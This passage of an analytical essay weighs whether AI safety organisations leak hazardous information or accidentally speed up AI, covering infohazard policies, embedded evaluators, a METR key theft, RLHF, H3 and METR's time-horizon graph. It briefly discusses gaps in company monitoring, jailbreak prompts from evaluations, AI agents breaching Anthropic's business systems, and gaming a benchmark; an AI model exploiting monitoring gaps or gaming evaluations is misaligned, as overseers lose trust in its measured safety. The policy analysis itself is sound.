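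Leahy went further in July 2020, when he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, at first an online group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. The group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. It answered critics' repeated safety concerns in *Why Release a Large Language Model*, arguing that outside researchers need full access to large models to study how they work, and that models of GPT-3's size had already proved not to be catastrophically dangerous. It also thought that more than 99 per cent of the harm from GPT-3's release came from OpenAI publishing its paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. However, the group said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, since nobody could know what it might do.

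This reasoning is consistent with Leahy's decision in 2019 if one accepts that others would soon have released similar models anyway. EleutherAI listed six comparable models that companies and institutes had already built, but by its own account almost no large models were public when it began. GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model. The volunteers' release therefore changed who could use such models, for safety research and for anything else.

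## Do more organisations leak more dangerous information?

Leahy and the Brown students each chose whether to publish, but information can also leak without an organisation deciding to release it, through a careless conversation, a stolen password or a dishonest employee. However, an organisation can only leak what it knows, and many AI safety organisations know nothing dangerous. A group that runs protests or introductory courses could leak all its files without helping anyone build a weapon or a better model.

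### What safety organisations know that could do harm

Some groups have unpublished research ideas, such as a theory of how neural networks learn that also suggests a faster way to train them. Only someone with the skill and computing power to try such an idea could use it, mostly AI companies. The idea stays secret until somebody else thinks of it, which can happen quickly. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) gives the example of "chain of thought", having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which several people discovered independently within two months of GPT-3's release.

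Evaluators have the results of dangerous-capability tests. A score showing that a model can help plan a cyberattack mainly interests governments and other developers, but criminals could use the prompts and transcripts behind it. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can try to block those prompts, and they may be useless within weeks. If people have already downloaded the model, nobody can fix every copy, so the prompts stay dangerous until criminals have something better to use.

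Evaluators may also learn confidential facts about a company's models, such as how the company trained them or where its monitoring has gaps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Rival companies and foreign governments could benefit from leaked training details until they caught up by other means, perhaps within months. Attackers could exploit a monitoring gap until the company closed it.

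### Counting the people who know

The points-of-failure formula counts every organisation, but the risk of a leak depends on how many people and organisations know the particular secret. If only two of fifty safety organisations know a secret and neither tells a fifty-first, the new organisation adds nothing to the risk of that secret leaking.

Conjecture, an alignment company that Leahy co-founded in 2022, applied similar arithmetic to its own staff. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) calculates that if each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74 per cent chance that all of them will. That falls to 21 per cent if each person has a 95 per cent chance, and to 4 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. Conjecture concluded that "trust does not scale" and that it should tell people only what they needed to know. If three people know a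 secret and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, there is an 86 per cent chance that all three will.

An outside evaluator adds little risk if many people inside the company already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year. If 1,000 employees know, the chance of a leak is 63.2 per cent, and telling six outsiders raises it to 63.5 per cent. If only 20 employees know, telling six outsiders raises the chance from 2.0 to 2.6 per cent, an increase of nearly a third.

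Having fewer evaluators isn't necessarily safer. METR works with four large AI companies, so one break-in there might expose secrets from all of them. If each company had its own evaluator, thieves would have more places to attack but would find less in each.

### MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted an unusually strict rule about sharing its research. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most results would stay internal unless MIRI expressly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

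MIRI was trying to find concepts clear enough to state the alignment problem precisely, and it couldn't predict where they would lead. Its insights might be like interval arithmetic, which gives an upper and a lower bound for each result and makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. In that case, MIRI should share them as widely as possible. Or they might be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning, although nobody could have built an image classifier from probability theory alone. MIRI thought the consequences of an insight might take five or ten years to appear, so it was prepared for very long delays.

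MIRI's other reasons had more to do with productivity than danger. Researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought because they didn't want to work out in advance whether each idea was safe to share. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely. MIRI also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas, and didn't want to spend time explaining them.

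MIRI expected substantial costs:

- It would be harder to attract new researchers and to judge them.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its insights.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and other scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

It was not very worried about the second of these, since few outsiders were working on the same questions. It also acknowledged that releasing a result late leaves others less time to build on it and makes duplicated work more likely. The policy would matter less if AGI was already close, because new theory would have little time to affect what AI companies built.

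Two years later Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main secret project had "largely failed". Neither he nor the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether they had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI published some other research that year, including new mathematical models of agents, but kept most of its work private.

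Outside critics might have found any flaw in the theory sooner. But many ambitious projects fail even when they publish their work, so the outcome isn't strong evidence against secrecy. It doesn't support secrecy either, because outsiders can't judge whether anything MIRI withheld would have been dangerous.

### Conjecture's infohazard policy

Conjecture published its policy partly so that others could hold the company to it. The policy covered only information that could bring AGI closer, such as code or theories for training networks faster, and not information that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture also wanted to hide its interest in certain techniques already in the literature, because that interest might draw attention to them.

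The policy sorted projects into three levels. Staff could discuss a *secret* project only with people on a written list, a *private* one only with named groups (such as the staff of another alignment organisation), and a *public* one with anybody. Any employee could ask to start a project as secret, and the default answer was yes. Making a secret project private required the agreement of every project member and of an "infohazard coordinator". Making a private project public required the agreement of every member and of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, as these outsiders.

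Leahy was the coordinator and knew about every secret and private project. Anyone, including senior managers, who leaked on purpose would lose their job, but Conjecture promised leniency for honest mistakes so that people would report them. Staff were to share sensitive information aloud rather than in writing where possible.

Conjecture also advised employees on awkward situations. If someone at a social event described an idea close to a secret project, the employee could listen but not discuss it, even if the two were unlikely to meet again. Discussing it required permission, which takes time, and Conjecture regarded the delay as a benefit. It also warned employees about online documents that keep deleted text in their editing history, and about bragging to romantic partners.

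Conjecture acknowledged that its policy had drawbacks. Colleagues who don't know about one another's work may duplicate it, and Conjecture thought that 99 per cent of ideas were valuable only as "brain food" for other people. Secrecy was also lonely for the staff, many of whom were young immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues, largely by talking about their projects. Conjecture thought that stressed or isolated people were more likely to leak information, so strict secrecy could partly defeat its own purpose. As a remedy, it considered letting a trusted friend know the outline of a project, but that would add another person who could leak it.

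The coordinator, Leahy, was also a weak point because he knew everything, decided whether a leak was deliberate, and could veto any newcomer to a secret project. The policy explained in detail who would decide what was hazardous, but gave only five examples of what they should look for. Biosecurity has a similar problem, and *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack* suggests a manual with clearer guidance, even if that guidance errs on the side of caution.

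Conjecture hoped other organisations would copy its info-hazard policy so that they could all exchange sensitive ideas under the same rules. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) says that by November 2022 none had publicly committed to a similar policy, and the company knew of only one that had adopted one privately. It also says the company had spent too long polishing its harmless research and would publish it sooner. A later LessWrong discussion, *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, turned up few other examples. One reply quoted Anthropic, which weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI and had a formal review for difficult cases.

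### What other fields do with dangerous findings

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, looked for lessons in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology. They wrote for AI companies, but much of their advice also applies to safety groups. They started from the fact that an organisation can publish a withheld finding later but can't withdraw one it has published. This favours waiting when people are very unsure whether a finding is dangerous, although MIRI's list shows that waiting has drawbacks too.

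Biologists have sometimes found a compromise between full publication and secrecy. In 2012 scientists who had discovered a new strain of a lethal nerve toxin left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but gave it to colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. In a better-known case, an American advisory board asked researchers in 2011 to remove key details of their method from an article on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers then paused such experiments for about a year while officials worked on safety rules, and *Science* eventually published the article. The board's request delayed publication but did not keep the details secret permanently. Its advice was not binding, and some scientists in an earlier case had said they would have published regardless of what it recommended.

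Cybersecurity researchers normally report a flaw to the product's maker first and tell the public only after the maker has fixed it. This works well for a prompt that defeats the safeguards of a model on a company's own servers, but badly for a downloadable model, because people can copy the file many times before anyone takes it down. Governments struggle to control digital designs for weapons for the same reason. For example, the plans for the Liberator, a 3D-printed handgun, spread illicitly in 2013.

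Wasil and colleagues proposed that each AI company set up a board to review risky publications, with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Researchers would also fill in a questionnaire about the harm their work could do. Both could become formalities, and reviewers might hesitate to block a paper that their managers were eager to publish. A safety group of nine people can't staff such a board. Several groups could share one, as Wasil and colleagues suggested companies might do later, but each secret would then reach more people.

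Their most original proposal, "responsive release", deals with scientists' fear of losing credit. Researchers would put a dated copy of a sensitive paper in a private, encrypted archive and publish it only when another team published something similar, or after a fixed period. In the seventeenth century, Robert Hooke similarly published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could later prove he had found it first. The plan could also delay findings that would help safety, so the proposal would let researchers appeal. A shared archive of the field's most dangerous papers would also be an obvious target for thieves.

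### The case against secrecy

Beren Millidge initially supported secrecy but changed his mind after seeing it in practice (*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, 2023). He had often heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, and later learned that it had been in the machine-learning literature for years, with mixed results. Because they meant to keep the idea secret, they had not searched the literature properly or tested the idea, and nobody else could correct them.

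Millidge also thought that secrecy rewarded exaggeration. Someone who claims to have a dangerous secret looks brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Managers can use secrets to avoid questions, and cynical ones can use them to isolate staff or threaten whistleblowers. Conjecture had tried to prevent exaggeration by declaring that access to a secret was no sign of status, but Millidge thought people usually treated it as one anyway.

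His argument about the size of the field applies most directly to small organisations. Capabilities researchers are far more numerous, share their work freely and quickly find out whether an idea works. If safety researchers hide their ideas from one another, they fall further behind. If a thousand researchers are divided among fifty groups that share nothing, each can draw on the ideas of only about twenty people. Letting a few trusted experts see everything wouldn't solve this, because most of the insights the field needs will probably come from people outside that circle. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his early discoveries, which would have been impossible if a few elite professors had kept physics to themselves.

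Millidge accepted that some ideas should be kept secret, such as a technique that made training a hundred times faster. He would call an idea hazardous only with strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works on real systems at scale, is not already widely known, and has no value for safety. These conditions are very hard to meet, because few small groups can afford to test an idea at scale and some of the most dangerous ideas will also have some value for safety. His evidence was personal experience with research ideas, so it does not justify sharing working malware prompts or an AI company's secrets.

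Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, argued for openness in response to a dispute over the work of ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR. He wanted the team to share its tests, its results, its observations of what AI agents did well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design that it couldn't separate from the results.

He reasoned that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company that thinks its model is weak will protect it poorly from thieves, and governments respond largely to what AI can do. He believed that a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk by "tens of percent". Sharing would also attract investment and help developers, but he thought this mattered less because developers already understood their models better than outsiders did and were working hard to improve them. He estimated that the benefits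 were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI, but called this a wild guess.

Christiano agreed that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus on a risk. He believed most safety researchers supported sharing this kind of information, and said he would become more doubtful if a relevant community turned out to oppose it. ARC Evals was more cautious than he was, leaving out the transcripts and the details of its agents when it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023.

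His argument is strong for overall results but much weaker for exact prompts, which are more useful to criminals than to governments. It also depends on people being surprised by AI. Christiano expected dangerous capabilities to become more obvious over time, which would make each new disclosure less valuable. But outsiders still can't see what happens inside AI companies before a release, and by 2026 this was what evaluators most wanted to examine.

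### Evaluators inside the AI companies

For years, outside evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also be using a dangerous model internally before these tests take place, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. That would make them better at finding danger, but it would also give them more confidential information that could leak.

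In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic can't veto publication of their analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models.

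OpenAI followed by naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who have staff-like access under an agreement on what they may publish.

The terms differ in what a company may keep from the public:

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company may do |
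|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The internal version of the report | Veto the review or remove any part of it |
| METR's six staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | Remove certain sensitive findings, but not veto publication |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Internal evidence | Remove any non-public information |
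| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Remove confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic did not use its strongest powers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it removed nothing from their review and that they changed none of their conclusions. Their access mattered, because examples left out of the public version of Anthropic's report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

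The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This time, according to METR, Anthropic let it share its broadest conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

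Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, because an account of how AI speeds up its research could show rivals what to copy. But secrecy also protects its commercial lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive mattered. METR also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree. Christiano's argument suggests that withholding the evidence is a real loss, because governments may need to know how fast AI is advancing.

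Evaluators still hold the information they redact from their publications, so they need their own security to prevent accidental leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that METR keeps from most of its staff. The levels cover information about METR's access to unreleased models, its relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding.

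### Known leaks and intrusions

There is no public record of an independent AI safety organisation leaking dangerous research, hazardous test results or an AI company's secrets. The nearest case is a theft from METR in March 2026, a month after METR described its precautions. Attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models and used $600,000 of credits in three weeks, according to ThreatCluster's *METR API Key Theft Results in $600,000 Credit Loss*. They found the key on a researcher's personal rented server, where a fault let unauthorised people in. In May, attackers also probed METR's public systems. METR said the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident, and it improved its security.

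GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about $600,000* notes that the researcher had no access to METR's most sensitive information, which limited the damage. The need-to-know rule worked as Conjecture's arithmetic predicts. But one person had put METR's key on a machine outside its normal controls, which can happen in any small group, whatever its written policy.

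AI companies have had incidents too. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intruders had not reached its source code, customer conversations or model weights, the trained numbers that would let a thief run the models. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's rules for security testers, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

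The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its models' weights. The engineer has since pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the threat came from an insider who had passed the company's checks.

These cases don't show that companies are more careless than safety groups, because companies have many more employees and thieves have much more reason to attack them. Small groups may also fail to notice a theft, or have no duty to report one. But the most valuable secrets, including model weights, are mostly at the companies, so closing small safety organisations would not remove the largest targets.

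The safety groups' clean record is also short. If ten evaluators had each held serious company secrets for three years, with a 9.5 per cent chance of a leak at each one every year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no leaks. METR's staff have had employee-like access at Anthropic only since October 2026, so most of the record comes from a period when evaluators had less to leak.

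## Does safety research advance AI capabilities by accident?

An organisation can keep every secret and still speed up AI through the work it publishes on purpose. This can happen in four ways:

- A method for making models safer also makes them better products.
- A discovery about how models work suggests a better design.
- A test of what models can do gives developers a score to aim for.
- A public demonstration attracts money and talent to AI companies.

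OpenAI produced the best-documented case of a safety method improving products. Anthropic made the discovery that university researchers later used to design a new kind of model. The main examples of tests and demonstrations come from small independent organisations.

### A training method that improves products

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 to work on what became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose which of a model's answers they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then use trial and error to train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores more highly.

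Christiano thought the simplest plausible ways to align AI would all involve humans judging what a model does. Such methods may fail once a system can fool its judges, but he didn't expect anyone to make much progress on that problem before a basic version of these methods existed. His team at OpenAI developed one until it was nearly ready for use, and other staff built it into products. In late 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which it had trained this way.

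Soon afterwards, Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He made a "wild" guess that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress in those years by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

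He gave several reasons for thinking the effect was small. Companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, and training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. ChatGPT drew so much attention mainly because it was easy to use and most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that holding such methods back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up in a rush, which would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

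Oliver Habryka disagreed. He guessed that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system by then, and it had many of the same people. When analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

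Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was willing to accept that figure, and guessed that the increase would bring AGI forward by a week or two and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka expected a larger effect, because he thought this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and might speed it up three to five times as much.

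The evidence on how much RLHF itself contributed is mixed. OpenAI trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate highly rated answers and the next with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF version was only modestly better, but OpenAI may have changed other things as well. Habryka's main counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he called economically unviable. He believed, based on an outsider's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

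Habryka also noticed that people had defended RLHF research with two incompatible claims: that it did little harm because somebody would have done it anyway, and that it did a lot of good because it might not have been done otherwise. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters. He is right, but this applies to the harm as well as the good. A safety group that excuses a side effect of its research as inevitable should discount the research's benefits for the same reason.

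### An insight that suggests a better design

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word (or part of a word) with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation this takes. State space models instead read a text in order and keep a running summary, so the computation grows almost in proportion to the length. In 2022 they were still worse than transformers at language.

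*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used interpretability research to find out why. Anthropic researchers had studied "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. They had argued that these heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Fu and his colleagues, who were mostly at Stanford, based two small tests on this work. In the induction test, a model must recall the symbol that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it sees pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must give the number that goes with a particular letter.

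The existing state space models did badly, which suggested that they could not reliably remember what followed a particular event or compare distant parts of a text. The researchers designed a new layer, H3, to do both, and tested it on ordinary web text. The last column below shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
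|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces plus two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.8 |
| H3 plus two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.6 |

H3 alone closed most of the gap with transformers. With two attention layers added, it beat them, and a larger version of this mixed model generated text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. But one of the older designs did almost as well with two attention layers added, and H3's interpretability-inspired layer improved on its perplexity by only 0.2.

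Alignment researchers took H3 as a warning. *Interpretability externalities case study* called it a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, but said that this type of design would probably never lead the field. One reader knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had lasted as models grew larger.

That reassurance is weaker now, because models of this general type have since become very large. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a new state space layer that learns which parts of a text to remember. It solved the induction test perfectly, even on sequences thousands of times longer than those it had trained on. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, co-designed Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. The chip maker Nvidia then built a family of models mainly from Mamba-2 layers, with a few attention layers. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Mamba-2 layers make generating text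 more efficient because their memory stays the same size as the model writes, while an attention layer's memory grows. The largest model in the family, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest H3 model.

Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for this. State space models already existed, and their speed was reason enough to improve them. *Mamba* reports another memory test in which H3's overall design scored 57 per cent with an older type of layer and 99.7 per cent with Mamba's new one, so the later gain came mostly from a new idea. Interpretability research helped by identifying what the older models lacked and providing a quick way to check whether a new design had fixed it.

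In the discussion of H3, one reader argued that most interpretability findings can help with either safety or capabilities but will mainly help capabilities, because capabilities work is easier and many more people do it. This reader advised researchers to study something narrower, such as how models represent values. Another reader objected that if there are many ways to make AI more capable, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be hugely valuable if such approaches are rare. This objection seems stronger for a small design improvement like H3 than for a discovery that would remove one of the main obstacles to more capable AI.

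### A test that becomes a target

METR's time-horizon graph is probably the most famous result from any independent safety organisation. METR gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* explains, METR then fits a curve to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

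A developer could raise a model's score on METR's tasks by training it on similar ones, without making it much better at anything else. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published a description of every task in its main collection, and that most of the few tasks lasting two to four hours were cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained a model on such contests could mislead the public into seeing a general advance when the model had mainly become better at hacking.

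Alternatively, the developer could use the results to find where its agents fail and fix the underlying weakness, which would be a real advance in AI capabilities. This creates a trade-off for evaluators, because a test that is harder to game is also more useful to developers.

METR's graph is a fairly poor guide for companies that want their agents to work for longer, and they can learn more from their own customers. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, but only to 31, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The upper limit of its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate itself. By February, the best models were already close to exhausting the expanded set, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR (2026) also warned that its tasks are self-contained,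 while most human projects that last for months involve working with other people.

People disagree about whether companies aim for the score anyway. *Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that companies do try to improve their time horizons and that this contributes noticeably to short-term progress, but it offers no direct evidence. Its author created one of METR's tasks and is now "less proud" of that work. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chip maker invested enough to keep up with the curve.

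A reader replied that METR first published the graph in March 2025, too late to have influenced any earlier model, and that AI improves according to scaling laws, whatever anyone wants. The first point is correct but doesn't address models developed since then. The second is weaker, because scaling laws describe how much a model improves with a given amount of computing power and data, but people decide how much to spend on them.

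In another online discussion, a METR researcher, speaking personally, said that if the graph mainly encouraged investment in more autonomous AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked plans would include targets such as 16 hours. The researcher saw no sign of this. Someone at a frontier AI company added that the company cared about long tasks for reasons unrelated to METR's test. Both had an interest in saying so, but their account is more specific than the accusation. METR has also taken some precautions, such as keeping many tasks private and not publishing a leaderboard.

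Evaluators can advance AI more directly when they build the software that turns a model into an agent. Poor software may make a dangerous model look harmless, but publishing software as good as a commercial product gives every developer a free improvement. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano accepted this downside when the improvements were small. Now that companies sell sophisticated coding agents, evaluators can often avoid the problem by testing models with those instead.

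### A demonstration that draws attention and money

Sage, a small organisation, runs the AI Village, a public website where visitors can watch AI agents at work. Three people were working on the project in 2025. Sage gave four agents from leading companies their own computers, a shared chat and an open-ended goal. In the first season the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. They later organised an event in San Francisco that 23 people attended. It was held in a park because the agents had failed to book a venue.

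Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, helped think of the AI Village and gave it $100,000. In *My pitch for the AI Village* he argued that watching agents succeed and fail would teach the public more than a list of scores. He wasn't much worried about adding to the hype, since AI companies already had plenty. He was "a bit worried" that researchers at those companies would learn what their models did badly and fix it, and thought this was the main way the project could do net harm. But he pointed out that the same objection applies to METR and Apollo Research, and thought both were probably doing good.

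One reader thought that capability tests do harm by default unless their makers stop AI companies from using them repeatedly to measure progress, and feared that less careful people would copy the Village. Kokotajlo asked whether his critics would also want him to suppress information about what AI can do. The reader replied that sharing a finding is different from building a system that lets companies repeatedly check whether their latest change has worked. This distinction is useful because a yearly report on how agents behave gives the public most of what it needs, while developers benefit much more from a test they can run every night. Neither Kokotajlo nor his critics gave an example of a model improvement or an investment that the Village had caused.

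METR's graph has a clearer link to money. METR published it to help people manage the risks of AI, but in January 2026 the prominent venture capital firm Sequoia Capital used it to encourage founders to build companies. Sequoia's article *2026* cited METR's measurements as evidence that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks.

This doesn't show that the graph increased investment. Sequoia's essay also relied on coding agents that its readers could try, and it listed more than ten AI products already on sale. Without METR, Sequoia would probably have written much the same essay with a different statistic. The graph has also helped to persuade journalists, policymakers and safety researchers that AI is advancing quickly. If investors respond faster than governments, the early effect could still be harmful. *Measuring is not enough anymore*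 argues that this has happened, but concedes that the survey of press coverage behind this view was neither comprehensive nor unbiased.

### What the *Safetywashing* study measured

These cases show that safety work can advance capabilities, but they were all chosen because somebody suspected that it had. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined a related question more systematically, namely whether common tests of AI safety measure anything different from general ability. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, an independent organisation.

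They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score, using a standard technique that weights the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The capability score accounted for about 71 per cent of that variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean the rankings were identical, and −100 per cent would mean one was the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score meant a safer model.

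| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike | 33.2% |
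| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. About half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

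A high correlation means that a company can get a better safety score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company, or a researcher who wants a grant, presents an improvement in general capabilities as progress on safety. So a funder should be suspicious if an organisation's only evidence of success is a higher score on one of these tests.

But a high correlation shows only that more capable models score better, not that safety research made them more capable. To find out whether a safety technique increases capabilities, researchers would have to measure a model's general ability before and after applying it. The study compared different models, so it can't show what any particular technique did.

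A high correlation also doesn't make the measured property unimportant. Truthfulness, for example, matters even if larger models are more truthful. Ren and colleagues advise spending less effort on problems that will probably go away as models grow, and more on those that will remain or get worse, such as sycophancy. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a test is good either, since a test that produced random scores would also have one.

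The study does show why a small group that has promised its funder a higher score on TruthfulQA might be tempted to make the model better at everything, since that may be the easiest way to raise the score. Groups that work on resistance to jailbreaks have less reason to do this, because more capable models didn't generally do better on jailbreak tests.

The study covered only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 40 per cent, which the researchers used as the upper limit for "low", is compatible with a true figure anywhere from roughly 0 to 70 per cent. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations can change. Ren and colleagues thought that some older tests of resistance to trick questions had once measured something distinct but no longer did, and they recommended checking the correlations again as training methods develop.

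### How much could a small organisation add?

Christiano expected the effects to be small on general grounds, because safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each additional researcher in a crowded field adds less than the one before. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 10,000 people work on capabilities, and that each safety researcher accidentally advances capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does on purpose. A group of nine safety researchers would then speed up progress by 0.009 per cent, or about 47 minutes a year. Fifty such groups would bring powerful AI forward by just over a day and a half for each year they worked. It would be hard to justify funding these groups at all if their safety research weren't worth that much lost time.

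An average is misleading, however, if nearly all groups have no effect and one finds something important. None of the four routes requires training a frontier model, so small organisations could still advance capabilities even if, as Marius Hobbhahn argues, they can't afford to train one. The H3 researchers made their diagnosis with two-layer models and never trained a model with more than 2.7 billion parameters. METR needs tasks and people to time on them, but not a model of its own. Kokotajlo estimated that running four agents in the AI Village continuously would cost $400,000 a year. RLHF is the partial exception, since it needed a company to turn it into a popular product, but a small group could now develop a similar method on a freely downloadable model.

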